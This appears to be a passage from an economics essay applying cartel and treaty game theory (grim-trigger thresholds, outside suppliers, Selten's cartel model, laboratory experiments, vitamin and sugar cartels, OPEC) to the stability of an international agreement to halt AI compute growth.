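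Adding a premium p to the cheat's payoff in the formula for a shared benefit gives

δ ≥ (k − v + p)/((n − 1)v + p).

With k = 3, v = 1 and ten members, a premium of 5 raises the lowest δ from 0.22 to 0.5, the same as for five members without a premium, so the higher price cancels the whole advantage of doubling the membership. A compute halt would have a similar weakness if the value of being the only state still racing rose with the number of rivals that had stopped.

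### The supplier who stays out

Unlike a member that cheats, a supplier outside the agreement breaks no promise, so it can openly sell as much as it likes at the price that the members' restraint has raised. In 1950, Stigler noticed the same problem with mergers. He wrote that the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, worked out when firms would join a cartel and stay in it. In their model, a cartel of k identical firms sets the price, and the firms outside take that price as given. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. If M(k) is a member's profit and O(k) an outsider's, the two conditions are

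M(k) ≥ O(k − 1) and O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

An outsider always earns more than a member because it sells more at the same price. This alone does not break the cartel, because the remaining firms set a lower price when a member leaves, and the leaver has to weigh its extra sales against the lower price.

The table applies their worked example to ten firms, each of which would earn 100 under ordinary competition.

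| Firms in the cartel | Member's profit | Outsider's profit | Profit of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 | 100.5 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 | 102.0 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 | 104.7 |
| 6 | 109.9 | 120.8 | 113.8 |
| 10 | 133.3 | – | 157.2 |

Three firms stay together because a member's profit would fall from 102.3 to 102.0 if it left. A fourth firm would not join, since it earns 104.7 outside and would earn 104.2 inside. The stable cartel raises the price by only 2.3 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if all ten joined. The seven outsiders increase their output and offset about 41 per cent of the members' cut.

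In this example, d'Aspremont and colleagues find that three is the only stable size for any industry of four or more firms. They also prove that a stable cartel always exists among a finite number of identical firms. No cartel is stable with infinitely many tiny firms, because one firm's departure has no effect on the price. The firms in their model react to a departure only by setting a new price, so the model leaves out the threats that a repeated game allows.

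von Auer and Pham (2023), in *Imperfect Collusion On Surveilled Markets With Free Entry*, note that surveys of cartel cases usually show an illegal cartel competing against some independent firms and adjusting as firms enter or leave the market. Such a cartel can still make money if these outsiders are small or slow to expand, since even half of its intended price increase brings in a profit. Outsiders do more damage to an embargo, because a target that can buy everything it needs from one of them loses little except the extra it pays.

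Barrett and other economists applied the same two conditions to environmental treaties in the 1990s. In a simple version that Karp and Sakamoto describe, the stable number of signatories is k/v, rounded up to a whole number. This formula gives the two signatories in Barrett's five-country example. With k = 3.5 and v = 1, four countries sign whether the world has ten countries or 200, so the extra countries in a larger world all free ride. If v doubles to 2 and k stays the same, only two countries sign.

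The number of countries that sign depends on the model's assumptions. Karp and Sakamoto show that in a second model three countries sign if the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, two sign if it rises more steeply, and more may sign if it rises less steeply. They also cite models in which large treaties survive because signatories can commit for several periods, or because a country's departure causes a costly delay before a new long-term agreement.

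Several small agreements might achieve more than a single one. *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions* models groups of two or three countries under one treaty, in which only a cheat's own group punishes it. Each group can hold if δ is at least 0.5. Suppose there are twelve countries, each unit of pollution cut by any country is worth 1 to every country, and cutting x units costs a country x²/2. Without a treaty, each country gets a net benefit of 11.5. One group of three raises this to 13.5 for its members and 17.5 for outsiders. Four groups of three would give every country 31.5, although an agreement among all twelve would give each 72.

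Small groups of countries are useful for cutting pollution because every cut helps. They would be less useful for a compute halt if countries outside the group could still build the system its members feared.

### Why four are few and six are many

Selten (1973), in *A simple model of imperfect competition*, ruled out cheating in order to study which firms would join a cartel. In his model, each of n firms first decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to take part in cartel talks. Those that take part propose quotas, which become binding if every firm they cover proposes the same ones. Every firm then chooses how much to sell, and members cannot exceed their quotas.

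The market is simple enough to show why size matters. If the firms sell a total quantity X, each unit earns a profit of 1 − X. All the firms together do best by selling 1/2, which earns them 1/4 in total, or 1/(4n) each. If one firm stays out, the others still limit themselves to 1/2 between them. The outsider's best choice is to sell 1/4, which leaves a profit of 1/4 per unit, so it earns 1/16. Joining is at least as good as staying out only if

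1/(4n) ≥ 1/16,

which means n ≤ 4.

With five or more firms, a cartel that includes every firm is no longer an equilibrium. Selten looks for a solution that treats identical firms identically, so each firm joins the talks at random, with the same probability. The table shows how often an effective cartel results.

| Firms | Chance that each firm joins the talks | Chance of an effective cartel |
|---|---|---|
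| 2 to 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 52.6% | 22.2% |
| 6 | 18.6% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 23.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 10.7% | 0.06% |

With five firms, most of the cartels that form have four members and one outsider. Each member then earns 0.0312 and the outsider earns 0.0625. Even the members earn slightly more than the 0.0304 each firm can expect on average when all decide at random. But no firm has more reason than another to accept the worse role, so they may fail to agree on who should be the outsider.

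Selten expected the dividing line to move with costs and demand, so the number five has no special meaning for treaties, but the reason for the line may still apply to them. In his model, as in Barrett's model of countries that keep every treaty they join, the problem is that some choose not to join. Even perfect inspection of a compute halt would not prevent that. Unlike Selten's identical firms, however, states differ from one another, and a large state that expects the agreement to fail without it has less reason to stay out.

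### Group size in the laboratory

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones in which two, three, four or five firms chose how much to produce. It compares their total output with the single-period Nash equilibrium. In Selten's market, total output in that equilibrium would be 0.67 for two firms and 0.8 for four, compared with 0.5 for a perfect cartel.

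Some of the two-firm markets were collusive, while three firms tended to produce about the equilibrium amount. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive and usually produced at least the equilibrium amount. The dividing line was therefore lower than Selten's, but the experiment did not test his model directly because these firms had no binding quotas to vote on.

Later experiments found a similar pattern when firms could not talk. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found that output became more collusive when the number of firms fell from six to four, and again from four to two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more collusion with two firms than with three, although the difference was not statistically significant among the managers they tested. These results may exaggerate how much the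 number of members matters for treaties, since governments can discuss what they intend to do.

In most such experiments, adding players also changes the payoffs, so cooperation could fall because the incentive to cheat is greater. To rule this out, Martínez-Martínez and Normann put people in groups of two, three, four, six or nine and kept the payoffs for complying together, cheating together, cheating alone and complying alone the same for every group size. In their basic game, each player earned 14 if everyone complied and 10 if everyone cheated, while a lone cheater earned 18, so the lowest δ that could sustain cooperation was always 0.5. Games lasted a minute on average, and players could change their choices at any moment.

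Cooperation still fell as groups grew. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to doubt about what the others would do. If each of the others is independently 90 per cent likely to start by complying, a player in a pair has a 10 per cent chance of facing a cheat at the start. In a group of nine, the chance that at least one of the other eight cheats is 57 per cent. The players also cooperated much less when they could choose any level between full compliance and full cheating, although one might expect that option to let trust grow gradually.

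Evidence from public-goods experiments is less discouraging about large groups. Martínez-Martínez and Normann report that Diederich and colleagues (2016) divided 1,110 people into groups of 10, 40 and 100 and found that larger groups contributed more. Nosenzo and colleagues (2015) compared groups of four and eight and found that the larger groups contributed more when each contribution brought every member a small return, but less when the return was high. But most public-goods experiments last for a fixed number of rounds, so they are only indirect evidence about agreements that rely on an open-ended future.

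## Which members leave first, and when?

Identical members all have the same reason to comply, so a threat that deters one of them deters them all. Real members differ, and an agreement needs a threat that deters the most tempted of them. Suppose state A has the familiar payoffs of T = 5, C = 3 and N = 1, while state B gains more by cheating and less by complying, with T = 6, C = 2 and N = 1. Each state i then has its own condition,

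δᵢ ≥ (Tᵢ − Cᵢ)/(Tᵢ − Nᵢ),

which gives 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. If both have a δ of 0.7, A gets 10 by complying forever and 7.3 by cheating, but B gets 6.7 by complying and 8.3 by cheating, so B cheats. A can foresee this and has no reason to comply alone. The agreement fails even though both states would be better off with it than without it.

A state with the average of their payoffs would need a δ of only 0.67, so it would comply. An agreement can therefore look stable when judged by its members' average payoffs and still include a member that will break it.

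### Why some members are more tempted

The table starts from A's payoffs and changes one of them at a time.

| How the member differs from A | Change in payoff | Lowest δ at which it complies |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | – | 0.50 |
| It has spare capacity to sell banned goods or train a forbidden model | T rises to 7 | 0.67 |
| It depends heavily on the trade that the agreement restricts | C falls to 2 | 0.75 |
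| It is less afraid of what would follow if the agreement ended | N rises to 2 | 0.67 |
| It would be in a weak position if the agreement ended | N falls to 0 | 0.40 |

Impatience lowers a member's δ but does not change these thresholds. A government with a δ of 0.45 would violate even the agreement in the first row.

Dependence on trade with Russia divided the coalition that sanctioned it in 2022. Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, notes that European states such as Germany, which had long relied on Russian energy, stood to lose the most. Germany rejected an embargo on Russian oil in April 2022 but dropped its opposition a month later.

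Weakness can increase a member's gain from cheating by reducing what it gets from the agreement, although the last row of the table suggests that weak members are the most loyal. In Gan's model of a pause between two AI powers, each country expects a certain share of control over AI if they race, and a pause preserves those shares. Suppose the leader's share rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The follower now expects less from both a race and the pause, but a successful breakout would still give it full control. With the payoffs Gan assumes, its gain from cheating rises from 0.7 to 0.88.

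In Gan's model, the two countries can sustain the pause only until a certain month, because compute keeps growing during it. That month is 18.9 with equal shares, 10.8 if the leader's share is 55 per cent, and 2.9 if it is 60 per cent. If the follower's share is 55 per cent, the pause can last until month 25.7. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of these changes matters more than the exact dates.

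Both countries in the model also have to pay for monitoring. The country that is harder to deter determines how much monitoring they need, and the country that gains less per unit of cost determines how much they will buy. These may be different countries, so an agreement can fail even if one is willing to comply and the other is willing to pay.

A member that is behind may have another reason to refuse a halt. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm, so a follower adds no risk until it catches up. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader pauses when its capabilities are far enough ahead of safety research. A halt that froze both sides in place would therefore require the follower to give up progress that is harmless in this model. A common ceiling above the follower's current level would let it make some of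 that progress.

### Quotas, payments and exemptions

The other members can keep a tempted member in the agreement by giving it more. A price cartel can do this with quotas. Suppose two firms divide a joint profit of 1 and either could take all of it for one period by undercutting the other, after which a price war would leave both with nothing. A firm with a share s complies if

δ ≥ 1 − s.

If one firm has a discount factor (δ) of 0.8 and the other 0.4, the first needs a share of at least 0.2 to stay in the cartel and the second needs at least 0.6. An equal split gives the second firm too little, but a split of 0.3 and 0.7 works. Some split works whenever the two discount factors add up to at least 1. The less patient firm may need the larger share, which gives both firms a reason to pretend to be impatient.

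States can use payments instead. In the earlier example of A and B, both with a δ of 0.7, A could pay B an amount p at the end of every period in which B has complied. B's threshold would then fall to (4 − p)/5. A's would rise to (2 + p)/4, because A would also save the payment when it cheats. B complies if p is at least 0.5 and A complies if p is at most 0.8, so a payment of 0.6 keeps both in the agreement.

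At a δ of 0.6, B would need at least 1 and A would pay no more than 0.4, so no payment works. A payment can work only if δ is at least 0.67, the threshold for a state with their average payoffs. Payments can thus make compliance depend on the members' average payoffs, but only if one member gains more from complying than it needs to stay in and can give part of that gain away.

The timing of a payment affects whether it deters cheating. If A pays at the start of each period, B keeps that period's payment even if it cheats, and p must be at least 0.71 instead of 0.5. A single large payment at signing may persuade B to join but does nothing to keep it in the agreement afterwards, because B has the money either way. Regular instalments work better if A can stop them as soon as it discovers a breach.

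B must also believe that the instalments will continue. A government that needs its legislature's approval every year can't promise much, and if several members share the cost, each may wait for the others to pay. Access to more AI chips would be a poor form of payment, since it would raise B's payoff from a breakout. Money, or a share of the income from existing AI systems, would carry less of that risk.

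Embargo members can also ask less of a reluctant partner. According to Wei, the coalition against Russia at first exempted Belgium's imports of Russian diamonds, France's imports of uranium and Italy's exports of luxury goods. An exemption raises C for the member that receives it, and nobody has to trust anyone to pay, but the target keeps some of its trade.

Wei's statistical study of sanctions found that states were more willing to form coalitions with partners that would add more pressure on the target, and less willing when a partner's foreign policy preferences differed more from their own.

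### Booms and expected declines

The member most tempted to leave may comply for years and then leave when circumstances change. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argue that the temptation is often greatest when demand is high. In their model, demand varies at random from one period to the next, and every firm sees the current level of demand before setting a price. A boom increases what a firm can take from its rivals today without changing the expected cost of a future price war, because next year's demand does not depend on this year's.

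Suppose two firms each earn 10 in a normal year and 50 in a boom year at the full cartel price, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. A firm that undercuts its rival doubles its profit for one year, but a permanent price war then leaves both with no profit. With a discount factor of δ = 0.6, the future profits at stake are worth 1.5 times the average annual profit of 30, or 45. That is enough to deter cheating in a normal year, when the gain is 10, but not in a boom year, when it is 50.

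The firms can save the cartel by charging less during booms. They have to cut the price until each earns 30 in a boom year, rather than 45, because lower boom profits also reduce what a cheating firm would lose later. Average profit is then 20, future profits are worth 30, and the gain from cheating in a boom is also 30.

A cartel that cannot adjust its price in this way does much worse. The 1984 version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, also considers firms that can charge only the full cartel price or the competitive one. In the example, such firms would have to compete in every boom, which would cut their average profit to 5 and the value of the future to 7.5. A firm that cheats gains 10 even in a normal year, which is more than 7.5, so these firms could not collude at all.

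The pressure to break an agreement varies over time, which is an argument for limits that members can loosen temporarily. An embargo could allow some sales while shortages made the target's offers unusually attractive. A ceiling on compute could rise a little when the pressure to exceed it was greatest, but a complete halt leaves less room for such adjustments.

Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, drop the assumption that a boom doesn't help predict future demand. In their model, demand rises and falls in a cycle, and firms know which way it is heading. The gain from cheating is still greatest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to collude in a recession, when a price war would cost them little.

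A single rise and fall in profit is enough to show the effect. Suppose two firms would each earn 32 in year 1, 35 in year 2, 32 in year 3 and 20 in every later year. As before, a firm's gain from cheating equals its own profit, and δ is 0.6.

| Year | Gain from cheating at the full price | Value today of the future profits at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 42.6 |
| 2 | 35 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 30 |
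| 4 onwards | 20 | 30 |

The cartel can charge its full price at the peak in year 2 but not in year 3, when it is limited to a profit of 30 per firm. Years 1 and 3 have the same demand and differ only in expected future demand. Haltiwanger and Harrington likewise find that, at the same level of demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

Their prediction depends on firms being able to expand. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* finds that the prediction can reverse if capacities are small enough. Firms that cannot serve the whole market still earn something during a price war, and they earn more when demand is high, so a price war costs them less when demand is growing.

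The evidence on timing is disputed. Rotemberg and Saloner point out that the price wars in the American rail cartel of the 1880s occurred when demand was high. Green and Porter had used the same cartel to support a model in which price wars follow unexpected slumps.

Countries in an embargo can face both kinds of temptation. A target that is desperate for a product will pay a high price for it now, as buyers do in a boom. If the target is about to build its own factories or find another supplier, the embargoing countries expect demand for their product to decline. The embargo will soon be worth little, so each would rather sell while the target still wants to buy.

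### Elections and growing capacity

A change of leadership can have the same effect as an expected decline. Suppose A has the familiar payoffs and believes that B's next government might leave the agreement whatever A does. With δ = 0.9, the future gains from the agreement are worth 18 to A, against 2 from cheating now, so A would cheat before the election only if it put the chance of B leaving above 89 per cent. With δ = 0.6, the future gains are worth only 3, and a chance above one-third is enough. B's current government can make the same calculation, so an election in one country may tempt both to cheat beforehand. For firms, *Cyclical Markups* finds a similar effect when expectations turn pessimistic or rates of return rise, since both make future punishment matter less.

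A member whose hidden capacity is growing poses a slower threat. Suppose A's payoff from cheating, T, starts at 5 and rises by 1 every year as it builds more factories or data centres. With δ = 0.8, C = 3 and N = 1, the grim trigger deters A only while T is at most 11, so it fails in year 8, when T reaches 12. If both states foresee this, neither has anything to lose by cheating in year 7, since the agreement will end a year later anyway. The same reasoning applies to year 6 and every earlier year.

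An agreement with no end date can unravel for the same reason. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) describe an endless prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor starts high and slowly falls towards 0.5 without reaching it. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If a lone cheat gets 5, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.6. The discount factor will eventually fall below that, so the players never cooperate, however slow the fall. If a lone cheat gets 4, cooperation needs only 0.5, and the players can cooperate forever because the discount factor always stays above that.

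Members could avoid this by renegotiating as the temptation to leave grows, for instance by raising the payments to A. Gan solves the game for one review date at a time, so the model's closing dates do not account for a country leaving early because it expects the halt to end soon.

### Agreements with an end date

If the agreement has a published expiry date, members are certain to cheat in the last year, which removes the reason to comply in the year before, and so on back to the first. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues show in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that this argument holds for any finite number of rounds, even if players care about the last round as much as the first. They call the result "disturbing" because people who play such games in experiments commonly cooperate at least some of the time. The argument needs strong assumptions, and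 cooperation can return if any of several of them fails.

Backward induction assumes, among other things, that both players know which round is last. Suppose two states do not discount the future, but their agreement has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each year. It will last ten years on average, and their discount factor δ is 0.9, well above the 0.5 they need to sustain cooperation. If the agreement were instead fixed at exactly ten years, it would unravel. Leaving the end date vague does not prevent this if both states know the latest possible date, such as year twenty, because they can reason backwards from it.

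That reasoning requires common knowledge, meaning each player knows the date, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. Negotiators could apply the idea by ending a compute halt when safety research meets an agreed standard, instead of on a set date such as the 2040 restart in Plan A. They would then have to agree on who decides whether the research has met the standard.

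The argument also assumes that a single round has only one equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna prove in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) that, under weak conditions, a long game with a known end can support almost as wide a range of outcomes as an endless one. They explain in a later paper that players need a threat to use against each other at the end, which exists if each player does better in one single-round equilibrium than in another.

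Suppose A and B also trade with each other. Each gets 3 a year if both keep their markets open and 0 if both close them. Neither gains by changing its policy alone, so both outcomes are equilibria. The states will still cheat on the halt in its last year, but they can agree to close their markets that year if either has cheated earlier. A state that cheats in the year before the last then gains 2 but loses 3 the following year, so a δ of 0.67 is enough to deter it.

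The familiar weakness of this threat is that both states would rather keep trading after a breach. Benoit and Krishna (1993) warn in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* that renegotiation may undermine equilibria that rest on such threats. A threat to change the terms of trade in the victim's favour would be more robust.

Doubt about the other player can also sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues suppose that B sees a small chance that A can only play tit-for-tat. If A is free to cheat, it has a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player, since its first unprovoked breach would reveal the truth and end cooperation for good. B has a reason to cooperate in case A really is limited to tit-for-tat. The number of rounds in which anyone cheats then has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game.

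With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 10 per cent doubt, the formula of Kreps and colleagues implies that A will certainly imitate tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. With a 1 per cent doubt, the figure is 602. They say that their limits are loose, so cooperation may last much longer. With a 10 per cent doubt, the formula guarantees that A will imitate tit-for-tat early in a ten-year agreement with monthly rounds, but it guarantees nothing if the rounds are annual.

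If B knows that A is only pretending, but A is unsure whether B knows, A will still keep up the pretence and B will go along with it, because both profit.

In a second version, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other really prefers mutual cooperation to cheating. This is closer to the position of two governments when each suspects that the other sincerely fears advanced AI. If both players have this doubt, cooperation until near the end is an equilibrium, but so is cheating from the start. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model experimentally and concluded that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

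A state may also be less tempted to defect in the last months of a compute halt than a player is in the last round of a repeated game, because a secret project takes time to produce a lead. In one version of Gan's example, the pause lasts 36 months, and from month 31.8 the follower can no longer catch up with the leader before the scheduled restart. However, Gan's payoffs do not cover every way a pause might expire. A state that started a few months early could still enter the resumed race in a better position than if it had waited.

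## What does the record of cartels show?

If payoffs never change, the grim-trigger condition implies that a cartel either lasts indefinitely or never gets going. Most real cartels last for a time and then end. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compares nine samples of cartels and finds average lifespans of between 3.7 and 10 years. Many cartels collapse within a year, many others last between five and ten, and a few last for decades. In case studies of 19 industries, the median duration was 6 years, but a handful of long-lived cartels raised the mean to 14. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

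*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 years and a standard deviation of 5.8 years, and the longest lasted 29 years.

All these figures depend on what counts as the end of a cartel. Potash producers formed eight successive cartels from 1877 onwards, which could be counted as eight failures or as one long agreement with interruptions. Even members of the organic peroxides cartel disagreed about whether it had ended. Two firms told the European Commission that one cartel had ended around 1992 and another had replaced it, while a third remembered a single cartel going through a difficult period. Some cartels also continue formally long after they have stopped affecting prices.

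### What ends a cartel

The table compares three of the samples. The first comes from Suslow's study of cartels between the world wars, the second from the case studies in the 2006 survey, and the third from the 2010 study.

| Main cause of breakdown | 71 international cartels, 1920–39 | 50 cartel episodes from case studies | 81 cartels convicted since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 24%, including disagreements | Under 10% | 7% |
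| Bargaining failure | Included above | About 25% | No separate category |
| New or growing outside suppliers | 16% | Just over a third | 9% |
| Antitrust action | 18% | Just over 10% | 60% |
| A member's request for amnesty | – | – | 21% |
| War or another outside shock | 42% | 15% | – |

Cheating alone ended few of these cartels. Levenstein and Suslow conclude in a 2013 article, quoted by Green and colleagues, that "cheating rarely destroys cartels". Older studies, which combine cheating with open quarrels over prices and market shares, seem to give it a larger role. In the case studies, which separate the two, such quarrels affected almost every cartel and ended about a quarter of the episodes. Cheating was also common, but many cartels continued for years despite it.

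The 7 per cent in the last column may be too low, however. Under an amnesty programme, the first member to report a cartel can escape punishment, and a member that reports has chosen to leave. Counting these members with the cheats raises the share to 28 per cent.

Firms also choose which cartels to report. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, confessed to fixing the price of methionine, a feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on the price because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not report its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market. In the wax cartel, Shell asked for leniency a month after a meeting in Hamburg had failed to agree on prices. Prosecutors ended the methionine and wax cartels, but the gains from collusion had already shrunk or become uncertain.

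### The cartels that nobody caught

Most modern evidence comes from prosecutions, which makes it hard to measure how stable cartels are. Suppose half of all cartels would last one year and half would last ten, and the authorities have a 10 per cent chance each year of uncovering any cartel still operating. They would catch 10 per cent of the short-lived cartels and 65 per cent of the durable ones. About 87 per cent of the cartels in their files would then be durable, compared with half of all cartels.

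Levenstein and Suslow accept that their sample probably misses many cartels that failed quickly, which would make the average duration too high. Other problems bias the figure downward. Prosecution cuts short cartels that might have continued, investigators often suspect that a cartel began earlier than they can prove, and the most successful cartels may never appear in any sample.

The 81 cartels operated for a combined 654 years, and 32 of them ended for reasons other than an investigation that began independently of their members' decisions. This count includes the amnesty cases and two cartels that ended for unknown reasons. The resulting rate of collapse is about 5 per cent a year, at which a cartel that nobody investigated would last around 20 years on average. But a cartel that collapsed early and left no trace could not enter the sample, so the true rate is probably higher.

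Legal cartels avoid part of this problem, since their members had no need to hide. They are also more like treaties. The members of most international cartels before the Second World War believed that their agreements were lawful but that no court would enforce them. They could meet openly, exchange figures and agree on penalties.

Legal cartels do not seem to have lasted much longer than secret ones. The international cartels of 1920–39 lasted 8.3 years on average, close to the 8.1 years of the modern sample, and those that ended before the war lasted only 3.7. A group of Japanese export cartels lasted ten years on average, but they had their government's active support. According to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, when cartels were legal, most ended for reasons such as war and disputes over market shares. Being able to negotiate openly therefore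 doesn't remove the difficulty of dividing the gains.

Open talks may still prevent false alarms. Between 1933 and 1935, American law exempted industries from antitrust rules if they adopted approved codes of conduct. A study described in Levenstein and Suslow's survey found that steel firms treated unexpected falls in demand as bad luck while their code was in force. After it lapsed, they responded with mild bouts of price competition but kept cooperating.

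The evidence on legal cartels has its own selection problem, because historians tend to study industries with good records or an eventful past. Contract dates also show only how long an agreement formally existed.

### Testing the incentive condition on vitamins

*Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021) directly estimates how much firms gained from colluding in four vitamin cartels of the 1990s. Counting collapses cannot show whether a cartel's members had stopped gaining from it. The Swiss drug company Roche had organised cartels in 16 vitamin products with 20 other firms. Six of these cartels fell apart in 1994 or 1995, and the other ten lasted until American prosecutors closed in on them in 1999.

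Members of the vitamin cartels could monitor one another unusually well. They received fixed shares of the world market, which they converted into tonnes each autumn. Managers met every three months to compare their sales and checked one another's figures against government trade statistics. The statistics were useful because each firm made a given vitamin in only one or two plants, usually in its home country, so a country's exports could reveal a particular firm's sales.

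Igami and Sugaya therefore assumed that the other members would discover any cheating after three months and that the cartel would then end for good. Members appear to have expected it to end this way. When the Japanese firm Takeda sold too much vitamin C, its three European partners threatened to leave the agreement unless it cut back, and Takeda gave in.

Nobody can observe what a firm would have earned if it had cheated or the cartel had collapsed, so Igami and Sugaya had to estimate both. They used data from years without a cartel to work out how buyers responded to price. They took Roche's cost per kilogram from its own records and inferred the other firms' costs from how much each had sold under competition, since a firm with lower costs would choose to sell more. They could then calculate each member's profit from keeping to its quota, from exceeding it until the next quarterly check,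 and from competing afterwards.

They set the annual discount factor at or near 0.8. In the symbols used earlier, cheating pays only if

T − C > [δ^L/(1 − δ^L)] × (C − N).

For δ = 0.8 and a lag of three months, the multiplier in square brackets is about 17. If profits were constant, a member would benefit from cheating only if it gained over 17 times as much per month while cheating as it lost per month after the breakdown.

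The ratio would be far lower for four identical firms. In the simple market from Selten's model, each of four firms earns 0.0625 by complying, 0.098 by cheating alone and 0.04 without a cartel, so the gain from cheating is only 1.6 times the loss from the cartel's collapse. For the vitamin C cartel to fail when its members could respond this quickly, it must have been adding very little to at least one member's profit.

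Igami and Sugaya found that the incentive to collude on vitamin C had probably become negative by August 1995, when that cartel collapsed. The incentives to collude on vitamins A and E and beta carotene remained clearly positive until 1999, and those cartels survived, so the outcomes matched the incentives in all four cases.

Outside suppliers account for much of the difference. In the 1980s, Chinese researchers developed a cheaper way to make vitamin C, and China's exports began to grow rapidly in 1992. By 1995 more than 20 Chinese firms had entered the market, but the cartel set its quotas for that year on the assumption that their output would stop growing. Demand for vitamin C also weakened. The two economists concluded that the cartel might have survived either problem alone, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*.

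Chinese exports did similar damage to the vitamin B6 cartel. China's share of the world market rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel gave up the following year.

Differences between members also affected cartel stability. In the vitamin C market, Roche sold about 22,000 tonnes a year during the cartel periods, while BASF sold less than 3,000. Igami and Sugaya simulated what would have happened if BASF had bought Takeda's vitamin business before the cartel began, instead of in 2001. Having one fewer member would have strengthened the incentive to collude. But if the merger had also cut the combined firm's costs by more than about 25 per cent, the cartel would have become less stable, because the gap between low-cost and high-cost members would have widened. Reducing the number of members may therefore not make a cartel more stable if the remaining members differ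 more from one another.

This is the closest thing in the record to a direct test of the theory, but it covers only one collapse and three survivals, in the four markets with the best data. The vitamin C result depends on the assumed discount factor. Igami and Sugaya also assume that members expected Chinese output to stay at its latest level. The 1995 quotas support this assumption, but a member that foresaw the growth would have had reason to leave the cartel sooner.

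Many of the vitamin producers competed with each other in several markets, but Igami and Sugaya found no sign that they planned to punish cheating in one market by retaliating in others.

The incentive condition may also explain why some cartels begin. Three pharmacy chains that made 92 per cent of pharmacy sales in Chile spent most of 2007 in a price war, selling some medicines below cost. That August, one of them started an advertising campaign that compared its prices with its rivals'. An advertising council ruled against the campaign in September, and a court upheld the restriction in November. From December the chains together raised the prices of more than 200 medicines. *Equilibrium Transition from Loss-Leader Competition* (2025) argues that the restriction removed the reason to undercut (in the terms used here, T fell), after which the higher prices could sustain themselves. The sudden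 change fits that explanation better than it fits a slow growth of trust.

### The sugar refiners' court

Genesove and Mullin studied the meetings of American sugar refiners who belonged to a trade association called the Sugar Institute. The refiners cheated fairly often, but their cartel did not collapse each time. Genesove and Mullin, quoted by Levenstein and Suslow, compare the Institute to a court "in which an accused firm might prove its innocence". A refiner could dispute the facts or argue that it had honest reasons for what it did.

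When a refiner broke the rules, the others usually ignored the breach or matched it. Outside the southern states, they did not return to the full competition that Green and Porter's model would suggest, or impose the harsher punishments that Abreu and others had studied.

Matching a small breach can be enough to deter it. Suppose a secret discount earns a refiner an extra $1,000 in the week before its rivals find out. They then match the discount for four weeks, which costs the refiner $300 a week. The refiner loses $200 overall, so the discount is not worth offering, and the rest of the agreement stays in place. Four weeks of matching would not be enough if the discount won a customer permanently.

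Cartels in other industries behaved similarly. Bromine producers usually settled violations of an international price agreement with a negotiated payment from one firm to another. Members of the vitamin A cartel told any firm selling above its quota to slow down, and a firm still well above quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others.

Minor cheating with minor punishment is hard to reconcile with most models of collusion, in which an effective threat of punishment prevents cheating altogether. Levenstein and Suslow call it an important challenge to the theory. Genesove and Mullin's evidence suggests that the sugar refiners were often more concerned with finding out what had happened than with punishing anyone to deter others.

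### OPEC, a cartel of governments

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a closer parallel to a compute halt than any group of companies, because its members are states. This also makes it harder to judge by the standard theory. Levenstein and Suslow exclude it from their survey because governments also seek economic stability at home and political influence abroad, and can enforce agreements in ways that firms cannot. A member may accept a loss of oil revenue that a company would not, or reject a profitable quota for political reasons.

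OPEC has set production quotas since 1982. It checks compliance largely against estimates by outside agencies and consultancies, since a government that exceeds its quota has a reason to misreport its output. Members have often exceeded their quotas, and OPEC has usually responded by putting pressure on them. In recent years OPEC and its partners, including Russia, have asked countries that overproduced to compensate with deeper cuts later. Like the penance in renegotiation-proof agreements, this compensation depends on the offender's cooperation.

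Saudi Arabia has carried much of the burden of holding the cartel together. In the early 1980s it cut its own output heavily to support the price while other members exceeded their quotas. It gave up in late 1985 and raised production, and the oil price fell by more than half within months. In March 2020, after Russia refused to make further cuts, Saudi Arabia again increased output and offered discounts. The two countries agreed on very large cuts about a month later, after the pandemic had eliminated much of the demand for oil.

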